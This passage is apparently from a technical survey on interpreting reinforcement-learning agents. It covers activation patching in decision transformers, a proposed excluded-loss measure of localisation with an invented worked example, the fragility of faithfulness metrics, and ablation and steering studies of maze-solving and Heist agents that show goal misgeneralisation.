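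The agent sees a ball or a key at the start of a corridor and has to walk to the far end and turn towards the matching object. Bloom again trained a PPO agent first and recorded 24,000 episodes. In two-thirds of them, he made the agent's choices much more random so that the recordings would include mistakes and recoveries. The transformer trained on these recordings usually went to the matching object when the RTG was 0.90 and to the other object when it was 0.

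The one exception occurred at high RTG, when the object to remember was a key and the matching key was at the upper end of the far wall. In that situation the network did not strongly favour either turn. If it took the most probable action at each step, it turned right twice, which brought the first object back into view, then turned right again and reached the correct target.

To trace the network's decisions, Bloom used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another instead of replacing it with a constant. He compared two runs with different inputs, "clean" and "corrupt", and measured how far a copied output moved the left-right logit difference back towards its clean value:

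$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}$$

In one comparison, the clean difference was −0.066, so left and right were almost equally likely. Changing the object to be remembered from a key to a ball moved the difference to −8.275, a strong preference for turning right. Patching showed that information about the object passed directly from the only observation in which the object was visible to the position where the network chose its action.

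When Bloom changed the RTG instead, the difference moved from −0.066 to −5.096. Restoring the output of the middle layer's MLP recovered 0.87 of the change, which would return the difference to about −0.72. Restoring the output of the last layer's MLP recovered none of it. The two results are compatible, although Bloom found this odd and suspected a mistake. The last MLP has no later components to influence, so patching it measures only its direct effect on the output. Patching the middle MLP measures its total effect, including any changes it causes in the last layer's attention heads.

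A recovery of 0.87 from one of 27 components is the closest this network came to the clear-cut results of the first. But it comes from a single situation, and Bloom warned that these changes could take the network outside the conditions it had trained on. The RTG also appeared at every time step in the context, always with the same value, and he noted that this repetition made the network harder to analyse. He reported no well-understood circuits and did not match behaviours to heads as he had in the first network. The work on MemoryDT therefore did not settle whether the heads of a larger agent would divide as cleanly.

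In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) then examined the same network's embedding space, the directions in which it represents its inputs. They found extensive structure there, which shifted the search from whole heads and layers to directions in the residual stream.

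## Measuring localisation in a policy with excluded loss

In the comments on *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom suggested measuring localisation with something like excluded loss, but he didn't work out how. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a policy, whether trained from reward or by imitation. Meyes and colleagues compared control agents' returns before and after ablation, but the return combines all of an agent's behaviours into one number. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to find circuits in GPT-2. Its measure is much like the one below, but it applies that measure to GPT-2 instead of the agent's own policy.

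The procedure below is therefore constructed from Bloom's suggestion and the original definitions of excluded and restricted loss. It has not been tested on a trained agent.

### Adapting the measure to an agent

A policy has no known formula to remove from its final logits, so the experimenter has to ablate components inside the network. Mean ablation is the closest equivalent of the original edit because it keeps a component's average output, just as Nanda and colleagues always kept each logit's average over all inputs (the constant term).

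A PPO agent also has no list of correct answers, so the policy version of excluded loss can't separate a general rule from memorised cases the way the original measure did. It measures only how much a behaviour depends on the removed components.

An addition problem has one correct answer, whereas an agent facing an obstacle can often turn either way. The experimenter must therefore decide which actions count as the behaviour. The full procedure has five steps:

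1. Choose a behaviour and collect states in which the intact agent shows it, such as observations with an obstacle directly ahead and a high reward-to-go (RTG). Use some of these states to select components and the others to measure their effect.
2. Choose a loss. It could be the cross-entropy on the intended action (the negative logarithm of its probability), the KL divergence (a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved from those of the intact policy), or the drop in return.
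3. List the components available for ablation, and choose a set $S$ from the list.
4. Measure the loss with the network intact ($L_{\text{intact}}$), with every listed component ablated ($L_{\text{none}}$), with only $S$ ablated ($L_{-S}$), and with everything on the list except $S$ ablated ($L_{S}$).
5. Repeat the measurements on states that call for other behaviours, and with random sets of the same size and type as $S$.

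The losses then give two normalised shares:

$$\text{exclusion share} = \frac{L_{-S} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}} \qquad \text{recovery share} = \frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{S}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

The exclusion share corresponds to excluded loss and measures necessity, while the recovery share corresponds to restricted loss and measures sufficiency. Keeping only $S$ is the same experiment as removing everything else on the list, so the recovery share of $S$ is always 100 per cent minus the exclusion share of the rest.

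Researchers already use shares of this form for language models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a single attention head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers are about to repeat a word from the text, this head makes the repetition less likely. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except this one mechanism, and compared the resulting KL divergence with the divergence after mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

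$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%$$

This formula gives a recovery share with KL divergence as the loss, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero. *MechRL* uses the same formula but divides by the divergence measured with every connection in the model cut.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The network is like Bloom's first one, with two heads and an MLP layer. In the test states, an obstacle is directly ahead and the RTG is high. Turning either way avoids the obstacle, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the two turns. The third column converts each loss back into a probability, assuming every state has the same loss.

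| What the experimenter does | Loss | Probability of turning away | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.95 | – |
| Ablates both heads and the MLP | 2.05 | 0.13 | – |
| Removes Head 1 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 80% excluded |
| Removes the MLP | 0.45 | 0.64 | 20% excluded |
| Removes Head 0 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 5% excluded |
| Keeps only Head 1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 70% recovered |

The loss can rise by 2.00 in total. Removing Head 1 raises it by 1.60, which is 80 per cent of that range. Keeping only Head 1 brings it down from 2.05 to 0.65, which recovers 70 per cent.

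The three exclusion shares add up to 105 per cent because the components interact. Head 1 recovers 70 per cent by itself, yet removing it from the intact network loses 80 per cent, so 10 points depend on Head 1 working with at least one other component. These points count twice, once in Head 1's exclusion share and once in the others'. The MLP in Bloom's network amplified the output of the heads, which would produce this kind of dependence.

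There is also an error in the opposite direction. Removing Head 0 and the MLP together has an effect of 30 per cent, since this leaves only Head 1. Removing them separately has effects of 5 and 20 per cent, which add up to 5 points less. This suggests that each can partly replace the other. The total is therefore 100 + 10 − 5 = 105. Two more measurements, keeping only Head 0 and keeping only the MLP, would complete the eight possible combinations. The experimenter could then calculate Shapley values, which always add up to 100 per cent.

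Interactions can also be small. McDougall and colleagues simplified two aspects of an attention head: which words it attended to and what it wrote to the output. The first simplification alone lost 4.8 per cent of the head's effect, and the second alone lost 18.9 per cent. Together they lost 23.1 per cent, close to the sum of 23.7 per cent.

An agent with only Head 1 has a recovery share of 70 per cent, but it would turn away from an obstacle about 52 per cent of the time, less often than an agent choosing among its three actions at random, which would turn away 67 per cent of the time. The share is high because the scale starts from a very bad agent. With both heads and the MLP ablated, the state embedding still pushes the agent forward and no other component counteracts it. Reports should therefore always give a recovery share alongside the losses used to calculate it.

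### What the wall states add

Suppose that removing Head 1 raises the loss on wall states from 0.05 to 0.15. The agent still turns away from walls about 86 per cent of the time, so the ablation has not simply disabled the agent. The loss rises by 1.60 on obstacle states but by only 0.10 on wall states, which is evidence that Head 1 is specific to obstacles. Measuring the loss on obstacle states alone could not provide this evidence.

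The strength of this evidence depends on how much the wall loss could have risen. In Bloom's network, wall avoidance relied mainly on the state embedding, which is not among the components to ablate. If ablating both heads and the MLP raised the wall loss only to 0.25, Head 1 would account for half of the possible rise. Goal avoidance at an RTG of 0 would be a fairer comparison, because it requires information that only the heads can carry.

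Random sets are little use in such a small network. Head 1 has only one other head for comparison, and an MLP layer is a different kind of component. In Bloom's larger agent, MemoryDT, an experimenter could compare one head with 23 others. Even there, a head chosen at random has a 1 in 24 chance of being the most damaging one to ablate. Comparing groups of individual MLP neurons would allow far more random sets.

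### When removing and keeping disagree

In the worked example, both shares suggest that Head 1 carries most of the behaviour. The two shares can also differ almost completely, as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They studied a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. The network receives two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture that matches one of the first two and needs the same label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network has to find the matching picture and copy its label. Heads that do this are called induction heads.

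All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree, and Head 3 was the strongest. The intact network was 99.99 per cent accurate. Removing Head 3 reduced accuracy to about 98 per cent, and so did removing the other seven heads together. Removing any other single head made almost no difference.

Normalised shares make the disagreement clearer. Assume that without any second-layer heads the network would guess between the two labels it is given and be right half the time. Head 3 then has an exclusion share of about 4 per cent and a recovery share of about 96 per cent. It can produce nearly all of the behaviour on its own, but the other heads together can do so equally well. Someone who measured only the exclusion share would dismiss Head 3, and someone who measured only the recovery share might conclude that the behaviour was located there. Singh and colleagues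 warn against relying only on removals for this reason.

The task did not require this redundancy. When Singh and colleagues trained the network from the start with only one second-layer head active, it still learned the task almost perfectly, though a little more slowly, whichever head they chose. A reinforcement-learning agent could likewise end up with several copies of a mechanism when its task requires only one.

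Redundancy may also affect which components an experimenter selects. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn while the model completed a repeated sequence of four words, a standard test for induction heads. Three of the five heads whose removal did the most damage were in the first layer. These three cannot be induction heads, because an induction head needs information prepared by an earlier layer. When one of the real induction heads was removed, the others may have compensated, while many later components depended on the first-layer heads.

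### Loss, log odds and return

The choice of loss can change how localised a behaviour appears, even when the network and the ablations stay the same. The next table compares three measures for the invented agent, still under the assumption that every obstacle state gives the same loss.

The log odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of turning away. For the return, suppose each episode contains ten independent encounters with obstacles, and the agent earns 1 if it survives them all and 0 otherwise. The last row gives the localisation index, calculated from the three shares after rescaling them to sum to 1.

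| Component removed | Share by loss | Share by log odds | Share by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| MLP layer | 20% | 49% | 98% |
| Head 0 | 5% | 24% | 63% |
| Localisation index | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Obstacle avoidance depends mostly on Head 1 when measured by loss, but the three components look almost equally important when measured by return. The intact agent survives ten encounters 61 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent without Head 0 and 1 per cent without the MLP. Small errors accumulate over an episode, so removing the MLP leaves hardly any return for a more serious ablation to remove. Because return can't fall below zero, it doesn't distinguish between bad agents and very bad ones.

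Changes in a confident agent affect the log odds more than the loss. When the probability of turning away falls from 0.95 to 0.86, the loss rises by only 0.10, because the agent still usually acts correctly, but the log odds fall by 1.15, almost a quarter of their range. The log odds better measure how much a component contributes to the logits, while the loss better reflects its importance to the behaviour. Keeping only Head 1 recovers 41 per cent by log odds and 70 per cent by loss.

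Return also needs a lower reference point. The intact pendulum agent that Meyes and colleagues trained had a return of −275.87. Dividing a damaged agent's return by this number would give a score that rises as the agent gets worse. The return of an agent that acts at random would be a reasonable zero point for the scale.

Accuracy has similar problems near 0 and 100 per cent. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small scored 99.5 per cent on the copying task and 0 per cent on simple addition. No ablation could lower the addition score, and an ablation that made the model much less confident at copying might leave the copying score unchanged. Huang therefore compared heads using the average log probability of the correct answer, which could still change in either case.

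### Loss or KL divergence

KL divergence does not require the experimenter to decide which action is correct. If $\pi$ is the intact policy and $\pi'$ the ablated one, the divergence in a given state is

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi'(a)}$$

where the sum covers every available action $a$. McDougall and colleagues chose it partly because zero has a clear meaning, namely that the ablation left the output unchanged. It is convenient for agents trained from reward, which have no recorded answers.

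However, KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose an agent facing an obstacle turns left with probability 0.90, turns right with 0.05 and moves forward with 0.05. If an ablation swaps the probabilities of left and right, the agent avoids the obstacle as often as before and the loss stays at 0.05, but the KL divergence is 2.46. The divergence also can't show whether an ablation made the agent better or worse, because any change makes it positive. Nanda and colleagues could report that removing the non-key frequencies improved performance only because they measured loss.

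Language-model researchers disagree about this choice too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) cites arguments for KL divergence, because it covers the whole distribution over words, and for task accuracy, because it ignores irrelevant words. It reports both measures. The choice may matter less than the example suggests, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that KL divergence and the circuit's error rate were highly correlated in all its experiments. But it may still matter for an agent that can go round an obstacle either way, because that agent has two correct answers and the tasks in those experiments had only one.

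### Recorded states or fresh episodes

In the simplest test, the experimenter records observations from the intact agent's episodes and feeds them to both the intact and ablated networks. Any difference in the loss must then come from the ablation, and the experimenter can test many sets of components without running the game again.

In a fresh episode, the ablated agent's own actions determine what it sees next, so the ablation changes the states the agent is tested on as well as the network. An agent without Head 1 might hit the first obstacle it meets, which would end the episode and leave no later states to measure. An agent stuck turning in a corner might go hundreds of steps without meeting an obstacle, so it would have a low average loss despite being useless.

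Recorded states have the opposite weakness, because they cover only situations the intact agent reached. A small ablation might do no harm in any of these situations but still lead the agent into an unfamiliar one, where it fails. For an agent with a memory, the recorded history also contains actions the ablated agent might never have taken. MemoryDT, for example, receives nine time steps at once.

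Ablating a component might stop an unwanted behaviour but also remove something the agent needs for the rest of its task. Live play would be more likely to reveal this than recorded states of that one behaviour.

A compromise is to start the ablated agent from recorded states and let it play for a few steps. Each ablation is then tested on the same obstacles, and the experimenter can still count actual collisions. The environment must be able to restore a saved state, which is easy in a grid world.

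### The average depends on the states behind it

The replacement value can matter as much as the loss, because it determines what information the ablation removes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation removes only information that varies across the inputs used to calculate the mean.

Mean ablation can miss a head's role in obstacle avoidance if the mean is taken only over states with an obstacle ahead. Suppose Head 1 lowers the logit for "forward" by 4 when there is an obstacle ahead and has no effect otherwise. Replacing its output with the mean over obstacle states also lowers the logit by 4, so removing the head appears to do nothing in those states. If one state in ten has an obstacle and the mean covers all states, the replacement lowers the logit by only 0.4, and the ablation removes most of the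 head's effect. Similarly, averaging only over states with a high RTG would preserve the head's usual response to a high RTG.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the general point in a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had written to run a known program. At each position in a text, the network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. The connection counts as necessary under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but as irrelevant under resample ablation, which replaces an activation with one from another input and so leaves the information intact. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network, but they recovered the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined that circuit with the same kind of ablation that the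 methods used.

Replacement values can also cause spoofing, and Huang acknowledges that spoofing could account for some of the effects measured with zero ablation. Mean ablation reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a component's mean output may not resemble any of its real outputs. For example, a head that outputs either −4 or 0 may have a mean of −0.4, which it never outputs. Resampling gives each component a realistic output, but if the replacements for Head 0 and the MLP come from different states, they may form a combination that no state produces. Recovery shares are more exposed to this problem than exclusion shares when $S$ is small, because keeping only $S$ means replacing nearly all the components.

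The ablation also has to remove the intended component. In the usual implementation of GPT-2, each attention layer combines its heads' outputs through one matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found existing code that tried to remove a head by zeroing a slice of the combined result. This removes a mixture of all the heads' contributions and leaves most of the target head's output in place. Its measured effects were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct ablation (a correlation of 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. A quick check is to confirm that the ablation changes the target head's output before the heads are combined and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

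### How stable the percentages are

Researchers who study language models call a recovery share faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues tested how much faithfulness depends on details of the method, using the circuit that GPT-2 small relies on to end a sentence with the right name. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remained when only the circuit was intact.

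The researchers who discovered the circuit reported a score of 87 per cent, using mean ablation on whole components at particular positions in the sentence. For the same circuit, ablating individual connections at those positions gave a median score well above 100 per cent. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at particular ones.

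The score also depended on when the averaging was done. The original score divided the circuit's average preference by the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. An invented example with two states shows how this can happen. In the first state, ablation lowers the agent's preference from 4 to 3, which is 75 per cent of the original. In the second, it raises the preference from 0.1 to 1.1, which is 1,100 per cent. The average preference is 2.05 before and after ablation, so the original method gives 100 per cent, but the average of the two percentages is about 588 per cent. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent for some individual sentences.

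We may learn little about the circuit from extreme scores like these. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that they often arise because the score is calculated by dividing by the size of the model's own behaviour. They found that unfaithfulness, the distance of the score from a perfect 1, tended to be larger for inputs on which the model's own behaviour was weaker and the denominator therefore smaller.

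*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how much a fixed circuit's faithfulness varies when only the sample of test prompts changes. With 200 prompts per test, the median variation was 5.6 percentage points. In one case it was about 122 points, because the model scored almost the same with an empty circuit as it did intact. The invented wall states have a mild version of this problem because their loss has a range of only 0.20. An error of 0.01 therefore shifts a share by 5 points, compared with half a point on the obstacle states. With sampling noise of a few points, Head 0's share of 5 per cent would be hard to distinguish from zero.

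The choice of inputs can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, using sentences built from several templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap. Similarly, when Bloom's agent avoided the goal, Head 0 mattered if it approached from above and the MLP mattered if it approached from the left. Averaging over both approaches would give each component a moderate share and suggest that the behaviour was spread across them, even if each approach depended on only one. Calculating separate shares for each kind of situation would avoid this.

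The method for choosing $S$ also matters. Li and Subramani selected circuits with two automatic methods and measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

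### Selected components and random ones

A set of components chosen for its large effect will usually beat random sets. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of equal size. Beating random sets is a minimum requirement, and it doesn't help an experimenter choose between the circuits that meet it.

Selection can also exaggerate an effect, because the components that look most important in one sample rank highly partly by chance. Huang dealt with this by choosing heads on half of the copying examples and measuring them on the other half. Removing one of the five selected heads raised the loss by 0.412 on average in the second half. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind raised the loss as much as the selected heads did. *Causal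 Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that repeats the whole selection process under the assumption that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. This compares the selected set with other sets chosen by the same process.

Evidence for specificity was much weaker in Huang's experiment with GPT-2 small. Ablating the selected heads harmed copying more than arithmetic, by 0.139, but about 8 per cent of the random sets showed at least as large a difference. When Huang used 500 examples of each task instead of 200, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27 per cent of the random sets matched it. The selected heads were important for copying in both runs, but neither run established that they were specific to it. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, did show a clear difference.

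## Maze and Sokoban agents, 2023–2026

Bloom's transformers learned by imitation, and one head's main function came from having to imitate failures as well as successes. An agent trained directly on reward does not have to imitate failures, so it is a better test of whether reinforcement learning itself produces localised behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have studied the internals of several such agents that solve mazes or push boxes. All of these agents use convolutional networks, and the component researchers usually study is the channel.

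### A mouse that ignores the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analysed a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. During training, the cheese always lay in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze.

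When the cheese was outside the top-right corner, the trained mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. The mouse could find its way through an unfamiliar maze even when it headed for the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal other than the intended one.

The mouse has to choose between the two goals at the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. In about 5,200 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance affected the choice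 even after they controlled for the number of steps, although the mouse can't walk through walls. They concluded that the network has several goals, and that the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team's first account of the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), describes how the researchers found the relevant channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted one set of activations from the other at a layer about halfway through, and called the difference the cheese vector. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 values. Looking through the channels the vector affected, Peli Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. By moving the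 cheese around and watching the grids, the researchers identified eleven channels that tracked its position.

Grietzer zeroed channel 55 in dozens of mazes. This slightly but reliably weakened cheese-seeking, and he noticed no other effect on behaviour. He judged this from plots of the mouse's preferred moves and did not score cheese-seeking or navigation numerically. The small effect is consistent with redundancy, since ten other channels in the same layer also tracked the cheese's position.

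Mini and colleagues tested all eleven channels together with resample ablation, replacing the channels' values with those from another maze. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the replacement preserves its location and changes everything else the channels might convey. If the cheese is in a different place, the location changes too. The first row of the table gives results for 200 mazes, and the other two rows give results for 30 mazes.

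| Effect of replacing the channels' values | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action at the decision square changes, eleven cheese channels | 11% of mazes | 40% of mazes |
| Average change in action probabilities, eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities, eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the random channels, the cheese's location in the other maze made almost no difference. The cheese channels therefore carry its location, which matters most at the decision square. Averaged over every square, however, about 70 per cent of their effect remained when the replacement preserved the location. One reason may be that the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction from most squares, so moving the cheese changes few decisions. The channels may also carry some information about walls, or the replacement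 values may not fit the rest of the layer, which would be a form of spoofing. Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also weakly influence behaviour in ways unrelated to the cheese's location.

These measures don't show how well the mouse could still navigate. A changed action at a decision square could be a competent turn towards the corner or a mistake. An experimenter could distinguish the two by removing all eleven channels in mazes without cheese and checking whether the mouse still reached the corner as often as it did with them intact.

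### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues then set a single value in channel 55 to +5.5, at a grid position they chose, and left the other 32,767 values in the layer unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze.

To measure this, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the shortest route to the target:

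$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. This difference compounds over many steps. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3 per cent of the time with the single-channel edit and 2.6 per cent with the eleven-channel edit. It could arrive more often than that by correcting its mistakes.

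The edits worked best for targets near the path to the top-right corner. One researcher estimated, without running the statistics, that editing eleven values would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits did. Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese, and described its representation of the goal as redundant and distributed. On that account, removing the eleven channels would leave some cheese-seeking intact, even if those channels work as described.

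### Belief or motivation

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why the channel wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, which should change when the cheese moves. One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the whole computation that attracts the mouse to the cheese, including the part that records its location. On this view, any motivation must consist of simpler operations that don't individually look like motivation.

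The commenter agreed, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. A sufficiently clever agent might respond to a false belief with various complicated plans, so editing its beliefs would not reliably produce a particular kind of behaviour, whereas editing its values might.

A simple model shows why ablation can't settle the question. Suppose the mouse's attraction to a square $s$ is

$$\text{pull}(s) = d \times b(s)$$

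where $b(s)$ is how strongly the network represents cheese at that square and $d$ is the strength of the drive to reach cheese. Setting either $b$ or $d$ to zero eliminates the pull, and the mouse behaves identically in both cases.

Edits can distinguish $b$ from $d$, because only $b$ has a position. Changing $d$ could strengthen or weaken the pull towards the real cheese, but it couldn't send the mouse to an empty square. Editing channel 55 did send the mouse to an empty square, so the channel must at least carry a location.

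Experiments with the cheese vector also support this reading. Subtracting the vector from the network's activations greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese in 100 mazes. This often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few mazes the two changes made the mouse behave differently. Adding the vector did nothing, which makes sense if the network already fully represents the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a vector for a general drive should have worked wherever the cheese was.

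In another reply, the researchers reported that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but that editing channel 42 seemed to affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. They suggested that each channel triggers cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. If so, the division between belief and drive is less clear, and the network may have no separate quantity $d$ to find. The drive would consist of the weights through which later layers respond to each channel, and ablating a channel would remove part of both the belief and the drive.

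An agent that sometimes approaches an object and sometimes avoids it would allow a better ablation test, because removing a record of the object's location should impair both behaviours, while removing a drive to approach or avoid it should impair only one. The mouse never had a reason to avoid cheese, but Bloom's first decision transformer approached or avoided the goal depending on the reward-to-go. Its Head 0 helped only with avoidance, so it looks more like part of a tendency to avoid the goal than a general record of the goal's location.

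### The wrong goal in the last convolutional layer

In mid-2023, another researcher looked for the source of the goal misgeneralisation in the same network by comparing pairs of mazes. The mazes in each pair differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channels that responded very differently to the two mazes were probably related to the choice of direction.

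Channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, was one of these. Its total activity was above 35 when the route to the cheese led up and no more than about 10 when it led another way. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for routes leading right, and several other channels also corresponded to one or two directions.

These channels were accurate only when the cheese was where it had been in training. When channel 73 was highly active at a decision square in such mazes, the cheese lay to the right 98 per cent of the time. With the cheese elsewhere, this fell to 33 per cent, and in the remaining cases the path to the right led to the corner. The mouse went right 98 per cent of the time in both sets of mazes. The later layers responded to the channel in the same way throughout, but a high value no longer reliably indicated the way to the cheese. (The two sets weren't perfectly matched, because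 decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese in the training region.)

Zeroing channel 121 raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent over 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. In 15.7 per cent of the mazes only the altered network found the cheese, and in 3.5 per cent only the original did.

This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it is weaker evidence that the wrong goal is located there. With the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse rarely needs to go up, so weakening any upward tendency should help. The same ablation would probably hurt performance in mazes with the cheese at the top left. A channel that represented the goal "go to the corner" should be active only when the mouse is heading for the corner, but channel 121 was also active when the path to the cheese led up. By the last convolutional layer, the network seems to have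 converted both goals into directions. The choice between them must depend on earlier layers, including the one with the cheese channels.

Ablating more channels also suggested that the behaviour is spread more widely. Zeroing the 16 channels in the last convolutional layer that seemed most relevant to one maze changed many of the mouse's moves, but it would still have gone to the cheese. Some of the changes may be due to spoofing, because zero was a poor replacement for channel 7, whose total normally ranges from about 20 to 55. Zero was a reasonable replacement for channel 121, which is often close to zero anyway.

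### An agent with several successive goals

The mouse had only one kind of object to find. A channel that followed the cheese might therefore have been tracking cheese specifically or whatever the current target was, and no test in that maze could distinguish the two. A later experiment used an agent with up to four targets. The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it must open locks with matching blue, green and red keys, in that order, before it can reach a gem.

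The experimenters put each of the four objects in turn at the end of a T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activity as the agent walked the same route. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different average levels, rather than a separate set responding to each. Over the course of a route, a channel's average activity for one object correlated closely with its activity for another (0.956 on average in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth).

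If the level identifies the target, shifting the level should change the target. The experimenters tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without a shift, the agent went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. When they added 4.8 to every value in the fourth layer, it chose the green key 94 per cent of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it chose the red key 52 per cent of the time. The agent could usually still reach an object, so the shift changed its destination more than its ability to navigate.

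The likely reason is that strongly negative values mark the areas the agent still has to visit. When it collects an object, the values around that object rise towards zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant therefore makes the network's activity look as it does later in the game, when the blue key is no longer the target. The experimenters were less sure why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key.

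They tested the explanation with a local ablation, setting the values in three arms of the maze to zero. The agent then always went to the fourth arm, although it could still have walked anywhere. Zeroing an arm kept the agent away from it, whichever object was there, so the values marked places, not objects. A set of 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time, and leaving out one important channel could reduce the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

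In this network, zero means roughly "nothing left to collect here", so zeroing these channels does more than remove a signal. The ablation worked by supplying false information in a form the network normally receives. Someone who assumed zero meant "no signal" might have concluded that the channels attract the agent to an object, when they record which areas remain to be visited.

### Could a different basis reveal specialised parts?

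As in the addition network, a mechanism can look spread out in one basis and localised in another. The Heist channels might have been mixtures of signals, with a separate direction for each target. The experimenters looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity with a larger set of units, only a few of which should be active at once. If the original channels mix several signals, the new units may separate them.

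The autoencoders had four times as many units as the layers they were trained on. When their output replaced the original activity, the agent performed at 99.6 per cent of its original level for the fourth layer and 102 per cent for the third. But the new units behaved like the old channels. When the experimenters set individual units to a range of values at one place in the maze, a single unit could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value. They trained five autoencoders on each layer to check the result.

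This makes hidden specialised directions less likely but does not rule them out. An autoencoder with more units than the layer has channels could reproduce the layer almost perfectly by copying its channels, and its units would then contain any mixing present in those channels. Most of the successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of the normal range, which may have produced responses that never occur in ordinary play. The local ablation is stronger evidence because it used a normal value.

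Specialisation also varied between layers of the Heist network. The first layer had five channels that each identified the blue key with over 90 per cent accuracy, five that did so for the red key and three for the gem. The network first detects each target separately, then combines the signals in channels that all the targets share.

Several goals might favour shared channels, but the comparison with the mouse can't establish this because the agents differ in too many other ways.

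| | Cheese maze | Heist |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | cheese | up to three keys, then a gem |
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 5 |
| Channels in the layer studied | 128 | 32 |
| Training levels | 100,000 | unlimited |
| Position of target in training | top-right region | varied |

A network with 32 channels may have to use each channel for more purposes than one with 128, even on the same task. Training the smaller network on the cheese maze, or the larger one on Heist, would separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture.

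### Plans in a Sokoban agent

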